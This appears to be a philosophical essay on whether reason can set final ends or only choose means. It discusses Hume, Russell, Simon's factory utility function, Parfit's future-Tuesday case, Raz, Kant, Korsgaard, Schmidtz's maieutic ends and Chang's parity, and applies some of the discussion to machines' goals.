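# Can an agent set its own ends? Reason, given goals and machines

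## What ends are, and why one seems to come first

An end is something that an agent pursues. A person's ends might include a medical degree, a quiet evening or the health of her children. For a machine, the usual word is "goal", which means the same thing. Working out how to reach an end one already has is called means-end reasoning, and hardly anyone doubts that doing it well is part of being rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) treats it as indispensable on nearly any account. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality in action involves anything else.

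Instrumentalism is the view that reason can judge means but never final ends, the ends that an agent pursues for their own sake. The view has a long history in philosophy and economics. If reasoning about what to do always starts from an end, something other than that reasoning has to supply the first one. It may seem to follow that no algorithm can settle which ends are rational, and that a machine must always get its goals from outside. Whether it does follow depends on the exact claim being made.

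### A run and a factory

*Choosing Ends* (Schmidtz, 2008) starts with someone who wakes up wanting to run two miles. The run is a final end if she wants it for its own sake, and an instrumental end if she wants it as a means to another end, such as health. It can easily be both. A means need not cause its end. If she wants some aerobic exercise, for example, the run is itself the exercise. Schmidtz counts whatever people actually pursue as an end, whether or not they ought to pursue it.

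If we ask the runner why she runs, she can say that she wants to be healthy. If we ask why she wants that, she may name a further end. Each answer also exposes her to criticism, since running might ruin her knees and leave her less healthy. The questions stop at a final end, which she pursues for its own sake. She cannot defend it as she defended running, by naming a further end it serves, because it serves none.

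For a machine, engineers often write the end down as a utility function: a rule that gives every outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as possible. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, in *Reason in Human Affairs*, a book of lectures from 1983, describes one that he had helped to design. With Holt, Modigliani and Muth he worked out a procedure for setting a factory's output, stocks and workforce. Its utility function was simply cost with a minus sign:

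$$U = -(C_{\text{production}} + C_{\text{changing output}} + C_{\text{lost orders}} + C_{\text{storage}})$$

The four men assumed a single uniform product and known expected sales for every future period. They also assumed a quadratic function, which kept the calculation manageable and meant that only expected sales mattered, not the full spread of probabilities around them.

The procedure is a small instance of expected-utility theory. In that theory an agent has a utility function $u$, a set of available actions, and a probability for each outcome $s$ under each action $a$. It takes the action with the highest expected utility:

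$$EU(a) = \sum_s p(s \mid a)\, u(s)$$

The end enters the procedure through the weight given to each cost, as some made-up figures show. Suppose that steady output costs 100 for production, 40 for storage and 10 for lost orders, or 150 in all. Varying output with demand costs 100 for production, 50 for the changes and 10 for storage, or 160 in all. The procedure picks steady output. Now suppose that the owner cares more about disappointed customers and triples the weight on lost orders. Steady output now comes to 170 and varying output stays at 160, so the procedure picks varying output. The arithmetic is correct both times, but it cannot determine which weight is right. Simon remarks that the theory in general does not explain where the values in the utility function come from.

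### The argument in five steps

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume famously wrote that reason is, and ought only to be, "the slave of the passions". *Against All Reason?* (Finlay, 2023) summarises Hume's view as the claim that practical reason is just theoretical reason in the service of desire, as when somebody works out the means to an end.

Bertrand Russell (1954), in *Human Society in Ethics and Politics*, quotes Hume's sentence and fully endorses it. Reason, he writes, signifies "the choice of the right means to an end that you wish to achieve", and has nothing to do with choosing the end. A traveller who wants to go to New York reasons well if she boards the plane for New York and not the one for Constantinople. Her wish to go there is a desire, and Russell holds that only desires, emotions and passions cause action, while reason regulates it. He concludes that the only irrational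 aim is one that nobody could realise. He thinks even the Count of Monte Cristo, with his burning passions, had no irrational aims and chose his means very well.

Russell presents this as the meaning of a word, so it proves little by itself. Others use the word more widely. *A Critique of Instrumental Reason in Economics* borrows the philosopher Max Horkheimer's contrast between "subjective reason", which fits procedures to purposes that people more or less take for granted, and "objective reason", which reflects on the purposes themselves and on what one ought to prefer. Someone who sides with Horkheimer can accept Russell's definition and still ask whether such reflection can succeed.

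Simon argues that reasoning turns inputs into outputs, so it can't reach conclusions without premises. When the conclusion is about what to do, the premises must include values to achieve as well as facts about the world, because no generally accepted rule of inference leads from facts alone to an "ought". He adds that trying to justify the premises by logic will "simply lead to a regress to new should's and is's", which somebody has again merely postulated (quoted in Spender, 2024, *Simon and Knight*). He concludes that reason is "wholly instrumental" (quoted in Smus, *Reason in Human Affairs by Herbert Simon*) and likens it to a hired gun that will serve any goal, good or bad.

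Simon's illustration, reprinted at length in IWP Books' *An Exercise for Sharpening One's Thinking* (2022), is an analytical reading of Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. Many of Hitler's "facts" are false, and better facts would answer them. But Hitler also cared only about a very narrow "we". Simon thinks that a reader whose "we" includes the whole human species has a conflict of values with the book that better facts or reasoning would not resolve in any obvious way.

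Put together and extended to machines, these claims give the following argument:

1. Means-end reasoning takes an end as input.
2. So it cannot justify the first end from which it starts.
3. An algorithm for choosing ends needs a standard of selection, that is, something that it uses to pick one end over another.
4. That standard acts as a further end, and it too must come from somewhere.
5. So no algorithm settles which ends are rational, and a machine's goals rest on what it was given.

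The argument is a composite of several writers' work. Hume, Russell and Simon support the first two steps. The fourth is based on Simon's regress, and his remark about utility functions comes close to the second half of the fifth. The third step and the conclusion about algorithms in general extend what they wrote.

Steps 1 and 2 are close to a truism. They still leave much room for means-end reasoning about ends, because most of the ends people mention are not first ends. Simon argues that even "Live within your income" is open to dispute, since a student may do well to borrow to finish her education, and that debt differs from a gambling debt. In his view, a value is open to argument if satisfying it affects other values now or later, if the person acquired it, or if it serves some more final value. Reasoning can also show that two ends conflict. Russell's example is a man who wants to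 get drunk tonight and have his faculties at their best tomorrow morning.

Step 2 rules out means-end reasoning as support for the end on which everything else rests. Instrumentalism needs the stronger claim that nothing else could support that end either, which does not follow. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines it as the doctrine that the choice of means can be more or less rational but ends cannot, so that reason never requires one end rather than another except where the attainment of ends is at stake. Schmidtz argues that the model social scientists use moves from the idea that rational choice involves finding effective means to the conclusion that it involves nothing more. He rejects this inference and proposes that people can choose a final end for the sake of what he calls a maieutic end, the end of coming to have other ends.

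Steps 3 to 5 need more support than the truism provides. Step 3 is safe if read broadly, because any procedure that picks one end over another must contain something that makes the difference, even if it is only a coin toss. But that reading makes step 4 doubtful, since someone who tosses a coin to choose between two hobbies isn't pursuing the coin. Similarly, a test for contradictions could rule out one of two incompatible ends even if the agent never pursued consistency as an aim. So step 4 requires a reason to think that every standard of selection works the way an end does.

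Simon's regress also applies to "is" premises, since he says that axioms and rules of inference rest on postulation too. Yet few people conclude that no algorithm can settle which beliefs are rational. If the regress rules out such an algorithm for ends but not for beliefs, the two must differ in some further way. One possible difference Simon points to is that people broadly agree on the rules for reasoning about facts, whereas after centuries they have not agreed on rules for reasoning about values. That is some evidence of a difference, but it concerns human opinion and does not show that rules for reasoning about values are impossible.

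Step 5 depends on what "rational" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what would make an agent's attitudes cohere from what the agent has reason to do. Its example is a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows which button will do it. He is perfectly coherent in intending to press the button. He also ought to intend it on a desire-based theory, which derives an agent's reasons from her desires, but he presumably ought not to on a value-based theory, which derives them from what is valuable independently of anyone's desires. If rationality is coherence, an algorithm could check a fair amount of it. If it depends on independent value, the question is whether an algorithm could detect that value, and the regress alone does not answer it. Step 5 looks strongest on a desire-based theory, but that theory already assumes much of what the argument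 is supposed to establish.

### Three senses of "given"

The word "given" in the last step can mean three things. An end is causally given if something other than the agent's own choice produced it. It is an unjustified starting point if the agent's other reasons do not support it. It is fixed if the agent cannot revise it.

An end can be causally given without being unjustified or fixed, and survival is an example. As Schmidtz observes, most people never chose to want to go on living; they simply find that they do. But a mother who wants to see her children grow up has a reason to stay alive, so for her survival is not an unjustified starting point, even though she had that end long before she had children. Nor is it fixed, since she might give up her life to save theirs. Schmidtz argues that people can reject even an unchosen end, but that they need a reason to do so rationally. Until they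 find one, they keep the end, and he thinks this inertia makes unchosen ends useful as a fairly stable frame for judging other ends.

An instrumentalist will reply that the unjustified starting point has only moved, from survival to the wish to see the children grow up. It may have, but then whether an end is an unjustified starting point depends on its place among a person's reasons, and its causal origin does not settle that. Conversely, a person can choose an end herself without having a reason for it, as someone might who takes up stamp collecting on a whim.

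The goal in the factory procedure has all three properties. Its designers wrote the cost function, the procedure contains no other reasons that could support it, and no step of the calculation rewrites it. The fact that people put a goal into a machine does not by itself show that the machine cannot revise it, though programs like this make that inference easy. The same inference fails in the mother's case, and whether it holds for a machine depends on how the machine works, so each kind of machine needs its own evidence. The orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, is not such evidence, because a goal could be arbitrary and still open to revision.

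### Three questions for every case

Three questions separate these matters for any agent and any end:

1. What had to be in place before the agent adopted the end?
2. By what standard did the agent pick it?
3. Could the agent revise that standard, and by what further standard?

These questions are easy to answer for Schmidtz's runner. Before she settled on a two-mile run, she already had the end of getting some exercise. Her alternative was a stationary bicycle, and she could compare the two by asking which was easier on her knees, which took less time and whether the noise would bother the neighbours at that hour. She could also revise this standard. If she moved to a house without neighbours, she would stop counting the noise, because she had counted it only out of consideration for other people.

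The factory procedure did not choose its cost function, which had to be there first, so it has no standard of its own to revise.

The third question can be asked again of its own answer, because that answer names a new standard. The runner might, for example, examine her standard of consideration for other people. The series might end in a standard that the agent cannot revise, as the argument leads one to expect. It might also loop, with some ends supporting one another, or stop at a standard that the agent could revise but has no reason to.

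These questions apply to people with strange, unformed or vague ends, to an imagined machine that makes paperclips, to a bacterium, and to artificial agents that already propose goals to themselves. Russell's claim that only an impossible aim is irrational is the natural place to begin, because one convincing example of a possible but irrational aim would refute it.

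## Whether an end can be irrational in itself: future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit offered a possible example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a man who cares a great deal about his future experiences, and cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. During a Tuesday, he minds pain as much as anyone does, but he never cares about pain or pleasure on future Tuesdays. Given a choice between an agonising operation next Tuesday and a mildly painful one next Wednesday, he chooses the one on Tuesday.

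Parfit rules out the obvious excuses. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt far more, that he himself will suffer, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. He makes no mistake about means, since the Tuesday operation is what someone with his concerns should book. His aim of avoiding pain on the other six days is achievable, so on Russell's view nothing is wrong with it. Parfit still thinks the man is irrational. The man prefers agony to mild pain just because the agony will fall on a Tuesday, and that is no reason to prefer it.

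An instrumentalist can either look for a hidden mistake or conflict in the man, or accept that there is none and deny that he is irrational.

### What instrumentalists can say about him

Hume takes the second course. In the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) he writes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. He adds that it is no more contrary to reason to prefer what one knows to be one's lesser good to one's greater good, which comes close to describing the Tuesday man. He argues that reason discovers truth and falsehood, and that a passion cannot be false because it does not represent the world. We may loosely call a passion unreasonable if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that will not work, but even then the mistake is in the belief.

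This argument proves more than most instrumentalists want. Macleod points out in *Instrumental Rationality and the Instrumental Doctrine* that actions are not true or false either, so on Hume's premise it is neither rational to take effective means to an end nor irrational to neglect them. Macleod concludes that Hume probably rejected instrumentalism.

Fehige defends instrumentalism without that premise, starting from what it is for something to matter to a person. Roughly, she desires an outcome if, when calm and imagining it vividly and accurately, she would be happier at the thought of it than at the thought of its absence. The rational action is the one she believes would best fulfil her desires. No criticism can reduce the weight of a desire that meets this definition to zero. Fehige applies this even to people who want, for its own sake, to count blades of grass, own a saucer of mud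 or drink paint. He notes that such people usually have other desires to consider, such as staying alive or not being stared at.

This leaves plenty to criticise. A person may desire a means only because of a false belief, or think she wants something she has never properly imagined. She also has reason to change desires that conflict or have no chance of fulfilment. Fehige mentions the wish for cigarettes and the love of someone who does not respond. He judges such changes only by how much desire fulfilment they promise, and he challenges critics to find a case in which reason recommends a change on any other ground.

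Fehige discusses a case from Henry Richardson in which a politician plans to help homeless people in order to impress voters. While thinking the plan over, he is appalled by their condition and comes to want to help them whether or not he wins. Richardson holds that deliberation gave the politician a new final end, while Fehige holds that it showed him an end he already had. Fehige asks in what sense a desire was ever for a thing if simply grasping what it was for could remove it. But his definition guarantees this answer, because it implies that a person never really wanted any end that doesn't survive reflection. Both agree about what the politician should do, so the case does little to settle which of them is right.

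The Tuesday man is a better test, and he fares worse than the grass-counter under Fehige's principles. Suppose he is booked for the mild operation on Wednesday. On Monday he pays £50 to swap it for an agonising one on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning the agony is no longer in the future, so he pays another £50 to switch back. He has his original appointment again but is £100 poorer, which he could have foreseen. Fehige assumes, for simplicity, that a rational person counts her future desires as well as her present ones. On that assumption, the man should give weight on Monday to how badly he will want the pain to stop on Tuesday, and keep the Wednesday appointment. An instrumentalist who counts only present desires can't draw this conclusion.

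Fehige also argues that to imagine a pleasant state of consciousness one must be in it, and that everybody therefore desires every pleasant state to some degree. If the same holds for pain, the man could not vividly picture Tuesday's agony without suffering, and he would then want to avoid it. So either he has never really pictured it or he could not exist. The premise is hard to accept, because people can picture a toothache without having one.

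Sharon Street denies that the man must be irrational. She argues (*In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, 2009) that he seems irrational largely because philosophers describe him in so little detail. In her view, what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from that person's own values. If we add enough detail to make all his attitudes fit together, he is very strange but need not be making any mistake. For example, we might suppose that he screams on Tuesday but never tries to undo Monday's decision or regrets it afterwards, which removes the conflict over the appointment.

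It also makes him much harder to imagine, which helps Street, because a strong reaction to a half-imagined person is weak evidence. Parfit's answer, developed at length in *On What Matters* (2011), is that what agony is like gives everyone a reason to avoid it, whatever else they want. Anyone who still thinks the fully coherent man is making a mistake has to give up instrumentalism, but the example cannot compel anyone else to share that judgement.

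Before he chose the operation, the man already cared about his own experience, except on future Tuesdays, and Parfit doesn't explain the exception further. His standard was to have as little pain as possible, not counting pain on future Tuesdays. Whether he could revise that standard depends on what he could judge it against. Fehige would offer him the total fulfilment of his desires, Street his other values, and Parfit the badness of pain, which is the only one of the three that doesn't depend on what the man cares about.

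### Worthless ends, pursued well

The grass-counter is a clearer test case for the next two arguments because nothing in his life conflicts with counting grass. Suppose counting grass is worthless, and he divides a lawn into squares with string, counts the blades in each square and writes down the result. Is he rational to use the string?

Macleod argues that means are rational only if the end they serve is rational. He begins with what he calls proximate ends, which people pursue only for the sake of something more basic. Suppose a woman learns to drive solely to get to work faster, when walking would be quicker. Even an instrumentalist can call her end of learning to drive irrational. It would then be odd to call her choice of driving school rational, however carefully she compared prices. So in these cases the rationality of the means depends on the rationality of the end. Macleod concludes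 that the same is true of final ends, unless somebody can explain why they are different.

But an instrumentalist can explain this. The woman's goal of learning to drive is defective because it was meant as a way to get to work faster, and it fails to do that. A final end isn't pursued as a means to something else, so it can't fail in that way. The case therefore doesn't support the idea that final ends can be defective in themselves.

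Macleod next compares practical reasoning with an ordinary syllogism. A valid inference from an unjustified premise does not justify the conclusion, even if the speaker sincerely believes the premise. Similarly, he argues, an action that follows from an unjustified end is not justified, even if the agent really has that end. This is right about justification, but the instrumentalist can reply that by "rational" she means only that an action fits the agent's ends and beliefs, much as a person can reason consistently from a false premise.

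Macleod thinks examples count against this use of the word. On an instrumentalist view, a sadistic dentist who uses his training to torture patients acts rationally as long as his methods are efficient, and so does a serial killer who avoids capture. Macleod finds this incredible. Part of the reaction is surely moral, however, and it weakens when the end is harmless. Few people would be as reluctant to call the grass-counter's string a sensible choice. Macleod's view also makes it hard to say how the grass-counter with the string differs from one who wanders about the lawn and keeps losing his place. On his view, neither one's means are rational because their end is irrational, yet the first is plainly doing something better.

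Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, explains that difference by separating the reasons a person has from how well that person reasons. He assumes that the value of things gives people reasons, and he denies that merely having an end does. A would-be murderer does not acquire a reason to buy poison by making murder his goal. A person can also have reasons to take the means to an end she does not have. Raz imagines a woman who cares only about her career and has a two-year-old child. She has reason to buy food for the child, even though feeding him is not among her ends.

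Raz adds two arguments in *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise*, published the same year in reply to critics. First, an ill person's reason to take medicine is that the illness threatens her health, not that she has made recovery her goal. Second, an intention is just a fact about a person. A tree's leaning north gives nobody a reason to go north, and something would have to explain why an intention to go north does. For promises there is an explanation, because wider considerations determine when they bind. Raz knows of no similar explanation for goals in general, but he admits that this does not conclusively prove that none exists.

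Still, something has gone wrong if a woman has resolved to buy a car and knows that she must make an offer, but never intends to make one, whether or not the car is worth buying. John Broome explains this by saying that rationality governs the combination of these attitudes, so she ought either to make the offer or to give up the plan. Raz objects that if there is a reason to do one or the other, there is a reason to do each, since either would satisfy it, and so the murderer would have a reason to buy poison.

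Broome replied with a counterexample. A man who has reason not to be hungry this afternoon could eat the lunch in front of him or kill himself, and plainly he has no reason to kill himself. Raz replies that powerful reasons against an act do not show that there is no reason at all for it. To answer Broome this way, Raz has to accept that the man has some reason to kill himself, which is hard to believe. Raz instead explains the car buyer's case as a failure in how she functions as an agent. The same indecision could have stopped her from adopting a worthwhile end, so he sees no need for a special kind of rationality about means.

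Raz's view handles the grass-counter better than Macleod's does. The grass-counter has no reason to buy string, because there is no reason to count the grass, but he reasons well and the wandering counter does not. Raz's view also implies that the Tuesday man has a reason to avoid agony on Tuesday if avoiding it is worthwhile, whether or not he cares. Raz does allow that adopting a worthwhile goal can add to a person's reasons, which matters for choosing a career. But his account assumes that value gives people reasons whatever they want. Instrumentalists reject that assumption, so the account shows what they would have to give up more than it shows that they are wrong.

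### Ends from reason itself

Immanuel Kant held that reason supplies some ends of its own. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he treats setting an end as a free act. Guards can force a prisoner to dig a trench, but only the prisoner can make a finished trench his end. A desire may simply arise in a person, but on this view it becomes an end only when the person adopts it.

Kant then uses a regress of his own. If reason required no ends, it could treat every end only as a means to some other end. Since every action has an end, reason could then never require any action unconditionally. Kant holds that reason does require some actions unconditionally, so it must also require some ends. He names two, one's own perfection and the happiness of others. He excludes one's own happiness because it makes no sense to require people to want what they already want. He excludes the perfection of others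 because a person's perfection includes setting his own ends, which nobody else can do for him. A Humean will reject the claim that reason requires anything unconditionally.

Barbara Herman, in *Obligatory Ends*, tries to derive Kant's two ends from what it is to have a will. Some powers come with a standard for their use. A teacher's power to give grades is a power to grade by merit, and she misuses it if she sells a grade. Herman argues that the will, the power to act for reasons, likewise comes with a standard for what counts as a good reason. A teacher can resign, but nobody can act without using the will, so everyone who acts already has the end of willing correctly.

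The two obligatory ends are supposed to follow from the end of willing correctly. The first is one's own perfection. People make mistakes, so anyone who aims to will correctly must develop her judgement, imagination and self-control, and avoid ways of life that damage them. The second, others' happiness, follows less directly. Children become able to act for reasons only through attachment to other people, and adults also need others in order to act for reasons. Herman argues that other people's happiness has to matter to us because we affect their powers of reasoning mostly by affecting their happiness.

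People go to the cinema because they expect to enjoy it, and she doesn't think they should go to improve their minds instead. Enjoyment can justify going because it serves the obligatory end, since people who have no pleasure in their lives find it harder to think well, as depression shows. On this account, a desire alone justifies nothing. For Kant, someone who wants to hurt another person doesn't have even a weak reason to hit him.

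Herman's view counts against the Tuesday man, because a person needs to protect his powers of reasoning on Tuesdays as much as on any other day. But that seems to misplace the fault. If the agony lasted an hour and left his mind unharmed, Herman would have little to object to, while Parfit would object just as strongly. Herman's judgment of the grass-counter would depend on the details. She thinks that people should avoid long hours of boring, repetitive work, but occasionally spending an afternoon counting grass might do him good.

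The weakest step is the one from a standard to an end. Even if everyone who acts is open to criticism for acting badly, it doesn't follow that everyone has the end of acting well, or a reason to adopt it. A teacher who could never resign could still ask why she should care about grading fairly.

Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) that even an instrumentalist needs more than instrumental reason. If "take the means to your ends" is a requirement, people must be able to violate it. But if a person's end is whatever she is most strongly moved to pursue, someone who skips the dentist out of fear has not violated it, because her end at that moment was to avoid the dentist. To say that she failed to take the means to her end, we have to distinguish the end she committed herself to from what moved her. Korsgaard thinks that this commitment involves taking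 the end to be one she has reason to pursue. So there can be no requirement to take the means unless there are also principles about which ends to adopt.

A Humean can accept the first half of this argument and resist the second. Fehige defines desires by how a person would feel about an outcome, and he denies that a person's reasons must move her to act. On his view, the woman does want healthy teeth, fear stops her from going, and she may well be irrational. A Humean can therefore allow for this kind of failure without accepting any standard for choosing ends. Raz likewise explains the failure as a malfunction, although he agrees with Korsgaard that a goal affects someone's reasons only if it is worth pursuing.

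Korsgaard has a point against any Humean who thinks that desires justify everything. The rule that people should take the means to their ends cannot depend on a desire to follow it, because someone who ignored the rule would fail to apply it to that desire too. James Dreier, who is sympathetic to Hume, makes much the same point and concludes that this one rule binds people whatever they want. But the rule covers only means, so it doesn't determine which ends anyone should pursue.

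John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim apply the Kantian idea to machines in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2019). They call an agent autonomous if one can explain its behaviour by its reasons as well as by its causes. They argue that reasons must be general, so an agent may act on a reason only if it can consistently suppose that everyone with the same reason does so too. A thief who steals because he expects to get away with it fails this test, since shops would tighten security if everyone in his position stole. Hooker and Kim conclude that a truly autonomous machine would be ethical, but this does not show that any existing machine acts for reasons in this sense. The test also restricts how a machine may pursue its goals more than which goals it may have, so a grass-counting machine could pass. Wolfhart Totschnig makes a more ambitious claim about final goals, which belongs with the discussion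 of the paperclip maximiser.

These writers can all accept the first two steps of the numbered argument, that means-end reasoning takes an end as input and so cannot justify the first end. Korsgaard adds only that such reasoning cannot stand alone. Hume and Fehige can accept the later steps too, if "rational" in step 5 means more than making a person's desires fit together. So can Street, who thinks every standard belongs to somebody's values. Parfit, Macleod and Raz deny step 4 because they think a standard for ends can be a fact about what is worth pursuing rather than a further end. Herman accepts the first half of step 4, since she thinks willing correctly is itself an end, but she denies that this end has to come from outside the will.

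## Whether a final end can be chosen for a reason: a choice of career

Parfit, Macleod and Raz ask whether an end is worth having, while Schmidtz asks only whether choosing a final end can be rational. Even an instrumentalist might agree that it can, since choosing is an action, and a person can perform it as a means to something else.

Schmidtz gives the example of Kate, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but knows that she wants to settle on a career. She decides that surgery would give her one, and she goes to medical school. She might have pursued surgery for the prestige, but in the version that interests Schmidtz she comes to pursue it for its own sake.

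Settling on a career is a maieutic end, one that a person achieves by coming to have other ends. "Maieutic" refers to midwifery, and people have used the word for Socrates' method of helping students give birth to knowledge they already had. Finding someone to marry and choosing a subject at university are also maieutic ends.

### Choosing an end and pursuing it

If Kate took up surgery in order to have a career, surgery seems to be a means to having one, and so an instrumental end. Schmidtz replies that this confuses her reason for choosing surgery with her reason for pursuing it. She chose it because she wanted a career, but twenty years later she may operate simply because she cares about surgery.

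If Kate became a surgeon only for the prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason to continue. Her teenage wish to settle on a career also disappears, but because she has settled on one, and her reasons for operating remain. She may well still value having a career. Schmidtz distinguishes valuing a thing from pursuing it. He always values his car, for example, but he only has to pursue it if the parking brake fails on a hill.

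One could object that to choose something as a final end is to judge it good in itself, so the two reasons must be the same. Schmidtz thinks this is a question about human psychology, which definitions cannot settle. He may have cultivated his love of writing partly because universities reward people who love to write, but he doubts that he would therefore have to stop wanting to write when he retires. Similarly, a student torn between subjects may choose philosophy because she expects to come to see it as good in itself.

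Schmidtz seems right that people change in this way. But a reason to acquire an end may have nothing to do with the end's merits. Ruth Chang (2021), in *What is it to be a Rational Agent?*, adapts an example from Elizabeth Anscombe in which you can win a million dollars by coming to want, as a final end, to eat a saucer of mud. Chang uses it to argue that desires are not under the control of the will, since you can't simply decide to want the mud, though you might manage it with hypnosis. The example also shows that Schmidtz's distinction proves little by itself. Hypnosis might be a sensible way to get the million dollars, but it wouldn't make the mud any more worth eating. Schmidtz accepts this limit. He claims that final ends can be rational as choices and makes no claim about whether they are rational in themselves.

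Schmidtz takes another objection more seriously. Kate's wish to settle on a career goes away, but it was part of a more general wish to have something to live for, which may never go away. Perhaps she pursues everything, including surgery, to satisfy that wish. Schmidtz answers with the example of her marriage. If Kate loved her husband only as a way of having someone to live for, then after his death she should drop her devotion to him and look for a replacement. She can't, because by then she is devoted to him in particular. The example shows that someone can come to value an end apart from the purpose for which they chose it, although it doesn't show how often that happens.

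### From a starting point to a circle

Schmidtz next asks what justifies the wish to have something to live for, and he builds three models. In the first, he takes this wish as given, with nothing to justify it. Kate chose surgery to settle on a career, and she wanted a career in order to have something to live for.

The second model adds a reason for having something to live for. Schmidtz argues that it strengthens people's will to survive, which improves their chances of surviving. The chain now ends with survival, an end that people have as a matter of biology.

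He doesn't stop there because the will to survive varies. It can fade in someone who finds nothing to survive for, and it depends partly on her choices. He contrasts it with a taste for broccoli. If Ulysses expects the Sirens to take away his taste for broccoli, he shrugs and plans to eat something else. If he expects them to take away his wish to live, he ties himself to the mast. Someone who wants to live therefore has a reason to find ends that will keep her wanting to live. Once Kate has found them, she needs to stay alive in order to pursue them. In the third model survival becomes a means to the ends that it prompted her to adopt:

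survival → something to live for → a career → surgery → survival

Each arrow means that the end before it gives Kate a reason to adopt or keep the end after it.

Circular reasoning is usually worthless, as when a newspaper's only evidence that it is reliable is its own editorial. Schmidtz says his circle is not vicious, because its links are empirical claims that could be false. A career might turn out to give Kate nothing to live for, and then one of the links would be missing. The circle also takes years to form. At sixteen, Kate's wish to live gives her a reason to look for a career, even if she doesn't yet care about surgery. At forty, surgery gives her a reason to stay alive.

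The drawback of this defence is that at sixteen nothing yet supports her wish to live. Schmidtz admits that a person's ends cannot be thoroughly justified at the start. He thinks this does no lasting harm, because starting points are "more like launching pads than like architectural foundations", and a launching pad is meant to be left behind. A wish to be happy or to avoid boredom could also serve as a starting point, since either could drive someone to find things to live for.

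Two of the links are open to doubt. Schmidtz offers no data showing that having something to live for helps people survive, and some pursuits make survival less likely. A woman who lives for climbing without ropes may badly want to stay alive and still die young. The link from surgery back to survival assumes that having an end is enough to give Kate a reason to take the means to it, which Raz denies.

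A bigger problem is that almost any end can be defended with such a circle. The grass-counter could say that counting grass gives him something to live for and that he stays alive in order to count it. We can still ask why someone should have this circle of ends rather than another that is just as complete, although Schmidtz thinks that nothing is left to justify once every link has a justification.

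Schmidtz's partial answer is that some ends give a person more to live for than others. Kate enjoys playing jazz guitar, but her friends describe her playing as intolerable, so it can't give her the sense of competence that surgery does. A man who wants to be high for its own sake will become less able to pursue anything else, and nobody will be able to depend on him. An end can also be too easy. People who build model ships would lose interest if a ship took only a moment to assemble. He even criticises a chess champion who is completely satisfied with chess, if chess has destroyed the champion's capacity to care about anything else.

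These are sensible things to consider, but Schmidtz acknowledges that how much an end gives someone to live for depends largely on how important it feels to her. If the grass-counter finds his work absorbing and difficult, and it leaves room for other interests, his end meets these criteria. Parfit or Macleod would say that the criteria leave out the main thing wrong with his life.

Schmidtz shows that Kate's wish to survive is no longer given in the third sense, as an unjustified starting point, because at forty she has other ends that support it. Biology still produced the wish, so it remains causally given, and he already holds that people can reject it, so it was never fixed. His argument qualifies step 2, that means-end reasoning cannot justify the first end from which it starts. It cannot justify that end at the time, but it may do so later through ends the person has acquired since.

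### What has to be there first

In 1992 Harry Frankfurt argued that a person cannot usefully ask what to care about unless he already cares about something. His will must be "in certain respects already fixed" before he can consider what his final ends should be. Frankfurt allows that these existing concerns may change later. Kate fits his description. Before she considers surgery as a career, she wants a career, she wants to live, and she wants to be good at whatever she does. If she cared about none of these, she would have no way to tell a good choice of career from a bad one.

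Schmidtz agrees that people need a fairly stable starting point, but he adds three qualifications. They may have to leave it behind, as adults leave childhood behind. Their choices also gradually change their characters through habit, so in the long run the starting point may partly depend on what they choose. And a person often needs habit even to acquire an end she has chosen, since nobody comes to love someone by a single act of will. These qualifications are consistent with Frankfurt's claim, which is about what a person needs when the question comes up. If Frankfurt is right, needing some goals to start with does not distinguish machines from people.

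Bernard Williams made the stronger claim, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), that there must be at least one reason that has no further reason behind it and "holds itself up". Schmidtz replies that Williams has been misled by the picture of a building, in which the upper floors always rest on the ground floor. Schmidtz has already conceded that Williams's claim is true of Kate at sixteen, but it is false of Kate at forty if ends can support one another. Someone on Williams's side could say that they can't, any more than two people with no money can make each other rich by lending. Street would presumably disagree, because she thinks that people's reasons come from how their values fit together. Pointing to the circle can't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether it supports anything.

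Kate judged careers by how much each would give her to live for, and she can revise that standard. As she learns more about herself, she gets a more definite idea of what is worth living for, which she can use to judge new ends. Her standard acts as a further end, as stated in step 4, but over time her other ends come to support it.

### Two careers on a par

Sometimes this standard will not pick out a career. If Kate finds no decisive reason to prefer one, Schmidtz thinks she should eventually pick one and hope to grow into it, because waiting has drawbacks too. He compares her to a man who can't work out which car would suit him best, and who at some point does better to buy one than to go on looking. Schmidtz says there is no general algorithm for choosing final ends, but there is none for choosing means to given ends either, "at least not for beings like us". If so, the lack of an algorithm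 for ends does not show that reason can judge only means.

In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang argues that such choices are hard because the options are on a par, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), she uses the example of a career in accounting and one in skydiving. Her small-improvement argument is meant to show that two such careers are not equally good.

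Chang (2015), in *Featured Philosopher*, asks the reader to imagine a job in a bank and a job as an artist, neither of which is better than the other. The bank then offers another 500 dollars a month. The banking job is now better than it was, but it may still not be better than the job as an artist. If one number $v$ measured how good each job was, and the two jobs had been equal, this could not happen:

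$$v(\text{bank}) = v(\text{artist}) \ \text{ and } \ v(\text{bank} + \$500) > v(\text{bank}) \ \Rightarrow\ v(\text{bank} + \$500) > v(\text{artist})$$

So the jobs were not equal to begin with.

Perhaps one job is better and the chooser just doesn't know which. Careers are a poor case for ruling this out, since nobody has tried both lives. Chang uses desserts instead, in an argument that Goodman (2021) sets out in detail in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*. Someone who has tasted both apple pie and lemon sorbet knows how much she likes each. She may find neither tastier, even when the pie comes with whipped cream.

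Another possibility is that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, and that these are borderline cases. Chang concedes that the small-improvement argument is consistent with this explanation, and she argues separately against the explanation. She also needs to show that the options are comparable at all. She starts from the clear case that Mozart was more creative than some hopeless sculptor. If the sculptor improves a little at a time until he is as good as Michelangelo, no single step seems enough to make him incomparable with Mozart. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. But small-step arguments are notoriously unreliable where words are vague, since losing one hair never seems to make a man bald. Her case for parity therefore depends a good deal on her separate reply about vagueness.

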